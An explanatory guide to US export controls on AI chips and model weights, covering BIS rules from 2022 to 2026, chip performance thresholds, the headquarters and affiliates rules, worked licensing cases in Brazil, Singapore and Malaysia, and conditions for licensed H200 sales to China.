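# Export controls on AI chips and models between the United States and China, and what they mean for third countries

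## How American export control reaches AI chips and models

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. The United States applies them to the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and the controls exist mainly to limit which of them reach China, and how many. Since October 2022 the United States has issued, extended, shelved and rewritten the rules several times, and China has begun to write controls of its own. The American rules also bind companies outside both countries. A Taiwanese distributor that sells servers to a Malaysian data centre may need permission from the US government, even if no American takes part in the sale.

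### The law and the agency behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president regulate exports of technology and other items, as well as certain high-risk activities of US persons, and gives most of the work to the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences for them and investigates violations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out these tasks. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

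BIS can change that rulebook very quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a proposal, take comments and allow some time before a new rule binds anyone, but ECRA exempts BIS from those steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule that opened the way for licensed sales of some Nvidia chips to China, took effect on the day it was published, with no proposal beforehand. An interim final rule binds just as fast, but the agency invites comments afterwards and may then amend the text. BIS chose this form for its latest tightening. According to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November 2026, it became law on 19 November, and comments close on 19 January 2027. Sellers abroad had three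 days to find out whether they could still deliver, apart from a 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so e-mailing a chip design abroad counts, as does shipping servers. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts and is called a "deemed export". A reexport is a shipment or transmission of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another.

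*§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. A company in Bangkok makes such a transfer if it sells its servers to a neighbour or puts them to a new use itself. Any of these activities can require a licence, which is permission from BIS for a specified transaction. A company with a licence must still comply with local law, and doing so is not a defence if it violates the US rules.

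The EAR does not cover software and technology that are "published", meaning that anyone can obtain them without restriction. This is why BIS has not controlled AI models whose developers post the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) for anyone to download.

For a long time, export controls did not cover remote use either. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. It took a similar view of foreign customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, the same chips it could not buy. The remote-access rule of November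 2026 restricts such rentals but does not ban them all.

### When a transaction needs a licence

The answer depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use.

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. The most powerful chips belong in paragraph 3A090.a and weaker ones in 3A090.b. The ending ".z" marks products that belong under another code but reach the same performance. BIS measures a chip's power chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers,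 so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, among them China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the AI chip rules treat Macau in the same way. Sending advanced chips to a D:5 country or Macau requires a licence, as does sending them to a company anywhere in the world whose head office or ultimate parent is in one of them. Under this headquarters rule, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as a Chinese buyer.

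The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS connects with activities against US national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled items. Because these restrictions apply to named organisations, companies have found ways around them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers.

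The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later wrote a rule to cover affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it for a year. The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Anyone selling to a subsidiary of a listed company should first check whether the rule is in force.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on particular companies by writing to them. In May 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, and it withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. A company that receives such a notice may have to halt a shipment already in transit until it has a licence, as *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008) made explicit for a set of weapons-related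 controls.

Under Executive Order 12981 of 1995, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review license applications alongside BIS. The EAR set a review policy for each type of sale. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application by default and the applicant has to overcome that presumption, although BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual cases. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. The policy also affects who applies. When BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

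Some sales of controlled items need no licence application because they meet the conditions of a licence exception, a standing permission written into the EAR.

### A chip that never enters the United States

Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss nearly all of them. The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines that term as the immediate product. The rule also applies if the item comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself a direct product of such technology. The rule has several versions, including ones for Russia, Iran, certain companies on the Entity List, and advanced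 computing.

Suppose engineers in California design a chip as powerful as an H100, a Taiwanese foundry makes it, and a distributor in Taipei sells it to a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur. The engineers used American design software and the foundry runs American machines, either of which is enough to meet the production test. The chip's performance puts it in 3A090.a, one of the classifications covered by the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. This version also has a destination condition, which until January 2025 covered only certain country groups, not including Malaysia, and Chinese-headquartered buyers elsewhere. Since then it has applied worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR in Kuala Lumpur, although it has never been in the United States.

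That does not yet mean that the sale needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* treats this as a separate step. For Malaysia, the answer changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement excludes buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller files reports.

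In this example, the shipment from Taipei is a reexport. If the buyer later sells the servers to a firm in Penang, that sale is an in-country transfer, and the American rules apply again. If the buyer in Kuala Lumpur belonged to a Shanghai company, the headquarters rule would have required the seller to have a licence well before November 2026.

### The decisions from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS revised the thresholds to use TPP and performance density (computing power relative to chip area), which extended the controls to the A800 and H800. The same package introduced the headquarters rule, in force since November 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within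 the revised limits.

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, rather than only to certain destinations, and then eased the requirement by tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could buy largely without licences. China and the other D:5 countries remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries faced a national cap on chip imports.

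Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that each country in the middle tier could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and up to twice that if its government gave security assurances. A single buyer there could buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Cloud companies from the favoured countries could obtain a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. Those that did had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the favoured countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside them.

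The Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, under the new code ECCN 4E091. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if training had taken 10²⁶ or more operations. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the favoured countries. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. A further foreign direct product rule covered models trained abroad, treating a data centre full of US-controlled chips as a "plant" and the model as its product.

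BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its officials to ignore it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and GAO concluded a year later that it remained legally in effect. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

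The delay caused uncertainty because the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters rule to a different part of the EAR. Companies asked BIS whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed with the rest of the Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026), and BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the requirement "remains fully in force". BIS's May 2025 announcement about the Diffusion Rule therefore did not permit sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

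Policy on direct sales to China also changed during the same months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which amounted to a ban. BIS granted a licence in July, and in August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review for the more powerful H200.

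The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the controls on 19 November 2026. It extended them to data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered customers, added the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The rule's tiers, caps and classification for model weights are gone, but Morrison Foerster point to two provisions that remain: the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, and a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store such chips for customers outside the D:5 countries and Macau. The official text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where older rules use "AI", because an executive order changed the term.

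In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the drafting of its own rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce.

These reversals reflect two positions in Washington. Supporters of restriction want to stop China from obtaining advanced chips or using them remotely, because they believe American sales make up for what Chinese factories cannot yet produce. Supporters of conditional sale would let American companies sell China chips below the newest generation, under licences and other terms, to preserve the companies' revenue and keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. The Congressional Research Service recorded both views in September 2025, when the argument was about the H20. The two positions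 do not closely follow party lines. In May 2025, for example, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote jointly to Nvidia's chief executive after the company announced a research centre in Shanghai.

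## Working out whether a chip sale needs a licence

Anyone selling an AI chip that is subject to the EAR has to check four things before shipping it: how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, where the buyer's ultimate parent has its head office, and whether BIS has listed the buyer. The destination, the parent and the listing can each create a licence requirement on their own. For example, a supplier needs a licence to sell to an unlisted company in Germany if that company's ultimate parent has its head office in Shenzhen.

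### The chip

BIS set the thresholds for AI chips in October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula for total processing performance is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 in the formula is there because these steps count as two operations. The speeds on data sheets usually include both steps already, so a seller can multiply the printed speed by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The results are often the same, because a chip typically handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

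BIS counts only a chip's speed on ordinary, "dense" data, but data sheets often give a figure twice as high. Many chips can reach that speed by skipping zeros in suitably prepared data, a feature called sparsity. Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, so the dense figure is about 989.5 trillion and the TPP about 15,800. A seller who used the sparsity figure by mistake would calculate a TPP of nearly 31,700 and wrongly conclude that the H200 is too powerful for the case-by-case review that BIS opened in January 2026 for some sales to China, which has a TPP limit of 21,000.

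The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors, which in practice means production processes of about 16 nanometres and below. Without a density limit, a buyer could combine many small, efficient chips, each below the TPP threshold, into a system as powerful as one made of large chips.

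| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip that meets the description of 3A090.a is classified under 3A090.a even if it also fits a row for 3A090.b. The next table applies the thresholds to five data-centre chips, using the dense 16-bit speeds from their makers' data sheets.

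| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 3A090.a, through density |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | below both paragraphs |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 3A090.a |

For the three most powerful chips, the TPP alone determines whether a licence is needed. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review of exports to China, while the B200 is far above it.

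The other two need the density calculation. The L4 is a small card for running models rather than training them, and its TPP is less than an eighth of the H200's. But its silicon measures only about 294 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.6 and puts it in the same paragraph as the B200. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its computing power disabled. Its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 in the last row of the thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 in the row above, so it would have fallen under 3A090.b if Nvidia had made it 1.4% faster.

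A chip below the thresholds can still need a licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed one, without changing the thresholds. Nvidia told investors that the letter covered sales to D:5 countries and to companies with a parent there, and that it also applied to any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. So a seller should ask the manufacturer about such letters as well as about the chip's classification. BIS also presumes that some chips from less established designers belong in 3A090.a until the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise.

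*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary of the October 2023 changes, mentions an exemption for consumer applications. The exemption removes chips from 3A090 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres and their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a higher TPP, so the exemption does not cover it.

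The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also allows some sales of controlled chips under licence exceptions. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) split one of these exceptions in two. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers exports and reexports of specified chips to D:5 countries and Macau if the seller notifies BIS first. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers other controlled destinations and doesn't require that notice. Both are meant for 3A090.b chips and powerful consumer cards, so neither covers an H200.

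### The destination

Before the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. D:1 covers countries to which BIS controls exports for national-security reasons, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology. Including these two groups extended the requirement to many countries that are not American adversaries, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. BIS sometimes moves countries between groups, so a seller needs the current list, which BIS keeps in a supplement to Part 740 of the EAR.

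Morrison Foerster write that the November 2026 rule "restores" the requirement for these groups, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls it "current" in its summary of the rule, implying that it never lapsed. The difference could matter to a company that shipped chips to Riyadh without a licence in early 2026, for example. The doubt arises because the Diffusion Rule absorbed the older requirement into a worldwide one, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. But a seller who argued that no licence was needed in the interim would have a weak case. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) stated that the licence requirements for the three groups "remain in effect". The government also acted as if they did in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200, to one company in Saudi Arabia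 and one in the Emirates.

The five countries added on 19 November 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, are not under an arms embargo. BIS's only stated reason for including them is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with someone else. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), so a legitimate buyer there is much better placed to get a licence than a buyer in China seeking a B200.

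The requirement covers sales within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A company in Jakarta now needs a licence to sell its used H100 servers to another Indonesian company, even if the servers arrived years ago and never leave the city.

BIS excludes chips from the licence requirement if they are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The American company has to be the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) or the end user, so an American distributor in the middle of the chain does not qualify a sale for the exclusion. Whoever makes the shipment also has to file reports with BIS, whether that is an exporter in the United States, a reexporter in Taiwan or a company transferring servers inside Thailand. A Taiwanese server maker that sells to an American cloud company in Johor therefore has its own reporting duty and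 should settle in the contract who collects the information.

The list may grow, because the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. For now, rescinding the Diffusion Rule has removed the worldwide requirement, so a buyer's location in Chile, India or Germany does not trigger a licence requirement, though the buyer's ownership still may.

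### The buyer's parent

The headquarters rule, in force since 17 November 2023, covers chips in both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, along with the computers and related products that contain them.

The test is where the head office is, not where the company is registered. Alibaba, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou, so all its subsidiaries have a Chinese parent for this purpose. A seller has to trace the ownership up to a company that no other company controls, then find out where that company has its head office. Firms that have moved from China to Singapore are harder to judge. If a Chinese parent still owns the business, the move makes no difference. If the founders moved the parent as well, the seller needs better evidence than a lease on a small office that the company is really run from its new address.

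It was unclear whether the rule had survived the Diffusion Rule because the Diffusion Rule split the licence requirements between two sections of the EAR. It moved the requirement for 3A090.a chips from § 744.23, which deals with particular end users and end uses, to § 742.6, as part of the worldwide licence requirement, but left the requirement for 3A090.b chips in § 744.23. Once BIS had promised not to enforce the worldwide requirement, a literal reader could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence for a weaker 3A090.b chip but not for a B200, which falls under 3A090.a.

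The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026. BIS argued that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never applied to it. This argument makes good sense of the policy, but it is less convincing as an account of how a foreign distributor should have understood that promise, because the only text in force for 3A090.a chips came from the Diffusion Rule.

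The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had disagreed with BIS about the announcement on other grounds, finding on 12 May 2026 that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. If that is right, BIS had not lawfully suspended the Diffusion Rule, and sellers technically needed licences for far more than sales to Chinese subsidiaries. Neither BIS's position nor the GAO's supports the idea that Chinese subsidiaries could lawfully buy the strongest chips without a licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expect the GAO decision to have little practical effect, since the GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, but they think it added to the confusion.

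BIS made one concession. "Until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. This suggests BIS thought that some such chips may already have reached Chinese-owned sites. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or indicate when further notice might come. The concession applies to chips already in place, not to the sales that put them there. BIS referred companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, under which a company reports its own possible violation in the hope of a lower penalty.

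The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in the November rule about earlier data-centre projects with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". A company that supplied such a project between May 2025 and November 2026 should have a lawyer review the sale now.

### The lists, and the owners of the buyer

If a buyer is on the Entity List under the name it uses, free tools on US government websites can find it in seconds. The licence requirement depends on the buyer's entry. Many entries cover every item subject to the EAR, so selling those buyers even a chip well below the thresholds requires a licence.

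BIS has traditionally treated a subsidiary as a separate company, so its parent's listing does not extend to it. In September 2025 BIS reversed this with the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50% rule. Under this rule, a foreign company would face the same restrictions as its listed owners if they together hold 50% or more of it. The rule covers owners on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, as well as some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. It also counts stakes held through intermediate companies.

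BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, after a trade truce between Washington and Beijing. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolongs the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and does not explain the choice of date. It describes the suspension as lasting both "through" and "until" 10 January, so it is safer to treat that day as the first on which the rule might apply. Unless BIS acts again, the rule returns automatically, because the amendments are already in the regulations.

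Suppose a data-centre company in Nairobi wants to buy 100 H200s. A Chinese equipment maker on the Entity List owns 30% of the company, a Dubai trading company that is also listed owns 25%, and the Kenyan founders own the other 45%.

Today the sale needs no licence. Kenya is not a controlled destination, and the company has its head office in Nairobi, is not controlled by a Chinese parent, and is not itself listed. But its two listed owners together hold 55%, so if the suspension lapses, the seller will need a licence under the terms that apply to them. If the Dubai company held 15% instead, the total would be 45% and the rule would not apply, although BIS would still treat such large stakes held by listed owners as a warning sign.

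The rule applies the 50% test at each step in a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer. The holding company is covered because the listed company owns more than half of it, and the buyer is covered because the holding company owns half of it. Multiplying the stakes to get 30% would wrongly suggest that the buyer is not covered. The Treasury Department's sanctions use the same method.

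The Affiliates Rule adds relatively little for advanced AI chips, because the headquarters rule already covers any subsidiary of a Chinese company, listed or not. It matters mainly when the listed owners are outside the D:5 countries, or when several of them hold minority stakes, as in Nairobi. It would make a much bigger difference to sales of the ordinary servers, network equipment and cooling systems that a data centre also needs, because no headquarters rule covers them.

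A contract signed in December 2026 for delivery in February 2027 should therefore list all the buyer's owners and let the seller withdraw if the rule comes back.

### Three sales

A public university in São Paulo orders eight servers, each with eight H200s, from a distributor in Miami. The chips fall under 3A090.a, with a TPP of 15,832 each and about 1.01 million in total. The distributor needs a licence because Brazil is one of the five diversion-risk countries and the university has no American parent. The university passes the other two checks because it belongs to the state of São Paulo and is not on a list.

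The application goes to case-by-case review, where the university can describe its research, the building and the people who will have access. It would need to explain any joint laboratory with a listed Chinese university. BIS would not have required a licence if the distributor had delivered in October 2026. Even the Diffusion Rule, which American companies criticised as too strict, would have allowed this order without a licence, because it was far below the yearly allowance for a single buyer. The university can avoid the application by renting computing time from an American cloud company with a site in Brazil, because the exclusion covers chips that company buys.

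A software company in Singapore, wholly owned by a Chinese group in Hangzhou, orders 100 H200s from a distributor in Taipei. The sale needs a licence both because Singapore is among the five countries and because the buyer's parent is in Hangzhou. If the chips were going to a subsidiary in Frankfurt instead, the sale would still need a licence because of the parent.

The Singapore company is unlikely to get a licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review for H200s going to China and Macau, but it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. The group might therefore get a licence, under strict conditions, to use the chips in Hangzhou but not in Singapore. The milder review policy for the five countries is not enough, because the distributor also has to satisfy the headquarters rule. If the Hangzhou group is on the Entity List,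 the seller has to consider that as well, and from January 2027 the Affiliates Rule might extend the listing to the Singapore company solely because of who owns it.

**An American cloud company in Malaysia.** A cloud company headquartered in Seattle orders 250 servers, each with eight B200s, for its own data centre in Johor. A Taiwanese manufacturer ships them directly. The 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 72 million, seventy times that of the São Paulo order. Malaysia is one of the five countries, but the sale needs no licence because the end user is American and the exclusion applies, provided that the manufacturer files the required reports.

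Three details could change the answer. The cloud company might operate in Johor through a joint venture in which a Malaysian partner holds the majority, so the ultimate parent may not be American. It might plan to serve Chinese customers on a large scale, which would bring in the separate control on data centres' customers, and that control applies to American-owned companies too. Or it might later sell the servers to a Malaysian company, which would be an in-country transfer to a buyer the exclusion doesn't cover. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, so moving the servers to Jakarta would mean dealing with both the American and Malaysian governments.

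### Where sellers go wrong

The most expensive mistake of the past two years was probably treating an enforcement policy as a change in the law. Rosenbaum and Levitt warn exporters and resellers not to treat BIS's non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule as a "blanket safe harbor". BIS had stopped enforcing particular requirements, but older ones still applied. The same caution applies to the suspended Affiliates Rule.

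Other mistakes come from ending checks too early. A distributor may check the delivery address but not the buyer's parent company, check the buyer's name but not its shareholders, or check everything in June for a shipment that leaves in December. Some sellers rely on the manufacturer's classification for a bare chip and forget the complete server needs its own. Others assume their duties end at the port. According to EconoTimes, Malaysia's trade ministry has been checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix later left the country lawfully. A supplier in such a case will have to show what it knew when it sold the chips.

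Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. A signed statement from the buyer that the chips will stay in Bangkok is useful, but it does not protect a seller who had good reason to disbelieve it.

BIS publishes lists of warning signs, which it calls red flags. The general list in the EAR includes a buyer who is evasive about the end use, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a customer who turns down installation, training or maintenance that buyers normally want. The last sign matters especially for AI servers, because few companies would spend tens of millions of dollars on them and decline the support contract. In May 2025 BIS added guidance specific to AI chips, which told sellers to look out for customers who had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, companies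 whose head office they cannot locate, and data centres that do not confirm they have the power, cooling and space to run what they have ordered.

Power is the easiest of these to check with arithmetic. Nvidia's own eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so the 250 servers for Johor need about 3.6 megawatts before cooling. If a new company orders the same number and gives a rented hall with a 500-kilowatt supply as its address, most of the servers are going somewhere else. The seller then has to get a credible explanation, apply for a licence or refuse the order.

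The November rule makes such checks an explicit duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate their customers thoroughly, looking for any direct or indirect stake or influence from a D:5 country or Macau. Finding the ultimate parent is not enough, because a Chinese investor with 20% of the shares and two board seats may be relevant without being a parent. Small distributors will find this hard, particularly where company registers do not show the real owners. They may also get less help than before, since *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. If a sale remains doubtful after these checks, the exporter can apply for a licence, which is slow but produces a written answer.

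## Getting a licence to sell AI chips in China

Anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI chip in mainland China needs an export licence from the United States and China's permission to import it. The January 2026 rule made it possible to get the American licence for chips in the H200's class, and by May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 of them. China has let in only a small part of these, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping.

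### Which shipments qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews an application case by case if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. This bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, which often determines how quickly it can run a large model. The H200, at 4,800 gigabytes a second, and AMD's MI325X, at about 6,000, both qualify. The B200, at about 8,000, exceeds both the bandwidth and TPP limits.

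The chip must also leave from the United States, and its user must be located in China or Macau.

In its summary of the rule, BIS adds that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, on 15 January 2026, but the amended regulation doesn't include this condition. A chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 20,000 would therefore satisfy the regulation but not the summary, and a seller should ask BIS before relying on the omission. The difference hardly matters for a chip made only for China, as the H800 was, because the volume cap described below would limit its exports to half of its US sales, which would be zero.

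### What the applicant has to certify

The regulation lists nine certifications. An applicant that neither supplies them nor commits to supplying them before export remains subject to the presumption of denial.

The first requirements concern the American market. The applicant tells BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, gives the chip's main specifications, and explains any changes to them since launch. It also certifies that the exports will not delay any American customer's order beyond normal lead times. This certification covers all the applicant's advanced chips, so Nvidia would breach it if filling an H200 order for Shanghai delayed a Texas customer's B200 order beyond normal lead times.

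The applicant must also show that the exports will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is probably the hardest point to prove. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes the H200 and the B200 on closely related versions of the same process, so capacity used for one could in principle have gone to the other. An exporter selling chips already in stock can meet this requirement much more easily than one placing new orders with the foundry.

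Exports of a chip model to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to US customers since the chip went on sale there, it may export at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The regulation states the limit in computing power, so a million H200s with a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion would allow exports totalling about 7.9 billion. This gives the same result as counting chips, because both totals refer to the same model. US sales of B200s therefore don't raise the limit on H200 exports.

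The cap applies to all Chinese customers together. If Nvidia had already exported 440,000 chips, a new application could cover only 60,000. American sales count up to the date of the application, so later sales raise the cap only for later applications. Because the count is cumulative, a chip that sold well in the United States still has a large allowance after American buyers switch to newer ones.

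The applicant must then confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Companies on the Entity List may not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. To support this, the applicant obtains a description of how the buyer screens its customers and sends it to BIS with an account of the site's physical security.

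If the buyer intends to rent out the chips, BIS asks for a list of remote users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A company in Thailand that rents H200s located in Shanghai does not have to be on the list unless it has such a parent. A large Chinese cloud company's list would include nearly everyone in China who might use the chips.

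Cloud companies must also promise not to pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba and other Chinese developers often publish their weights for anyone to download. The regulation does not mention publication, so it is unclear how the promise applies to this practice. A cautious buyer would ask BIS before training an open model on licensed chips.

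Finally, an independent American laboratory has to check every shipment, usually by sampling, before it leaves for China. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first, which exposes them to a 25% duty. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

Nvidia can document its American sales from its own books, but it relies on the buyer for most information about how the chips are used. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. Checking them for a data centre in Shenzhen is difficult, because American officials can inspect sites in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

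### Why the same buyer gets different answers

The review policy depends on the chip, the route and the location. In the table, the chips are H200s and the company is private and headquartered in Shenzhen.

| Shipment | Review policy |
|---|---|
| From California to the company's data centre in Shenzhen | case by case |
| From Taipei to the same data centre | presumption of denial |
| From California to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia | presumption of denial |
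| From the Shenzhen site to another company in Beijing | presumption of denial |

The third row matches the Hangzhou group's order for Singapore in the previous section. The result is odd, because American officials could inspect the chips more easily in Johor than in Shenzhen. But when an application falls under more than one policy, the regulation applies the one for Chinese-headquartered buyers.

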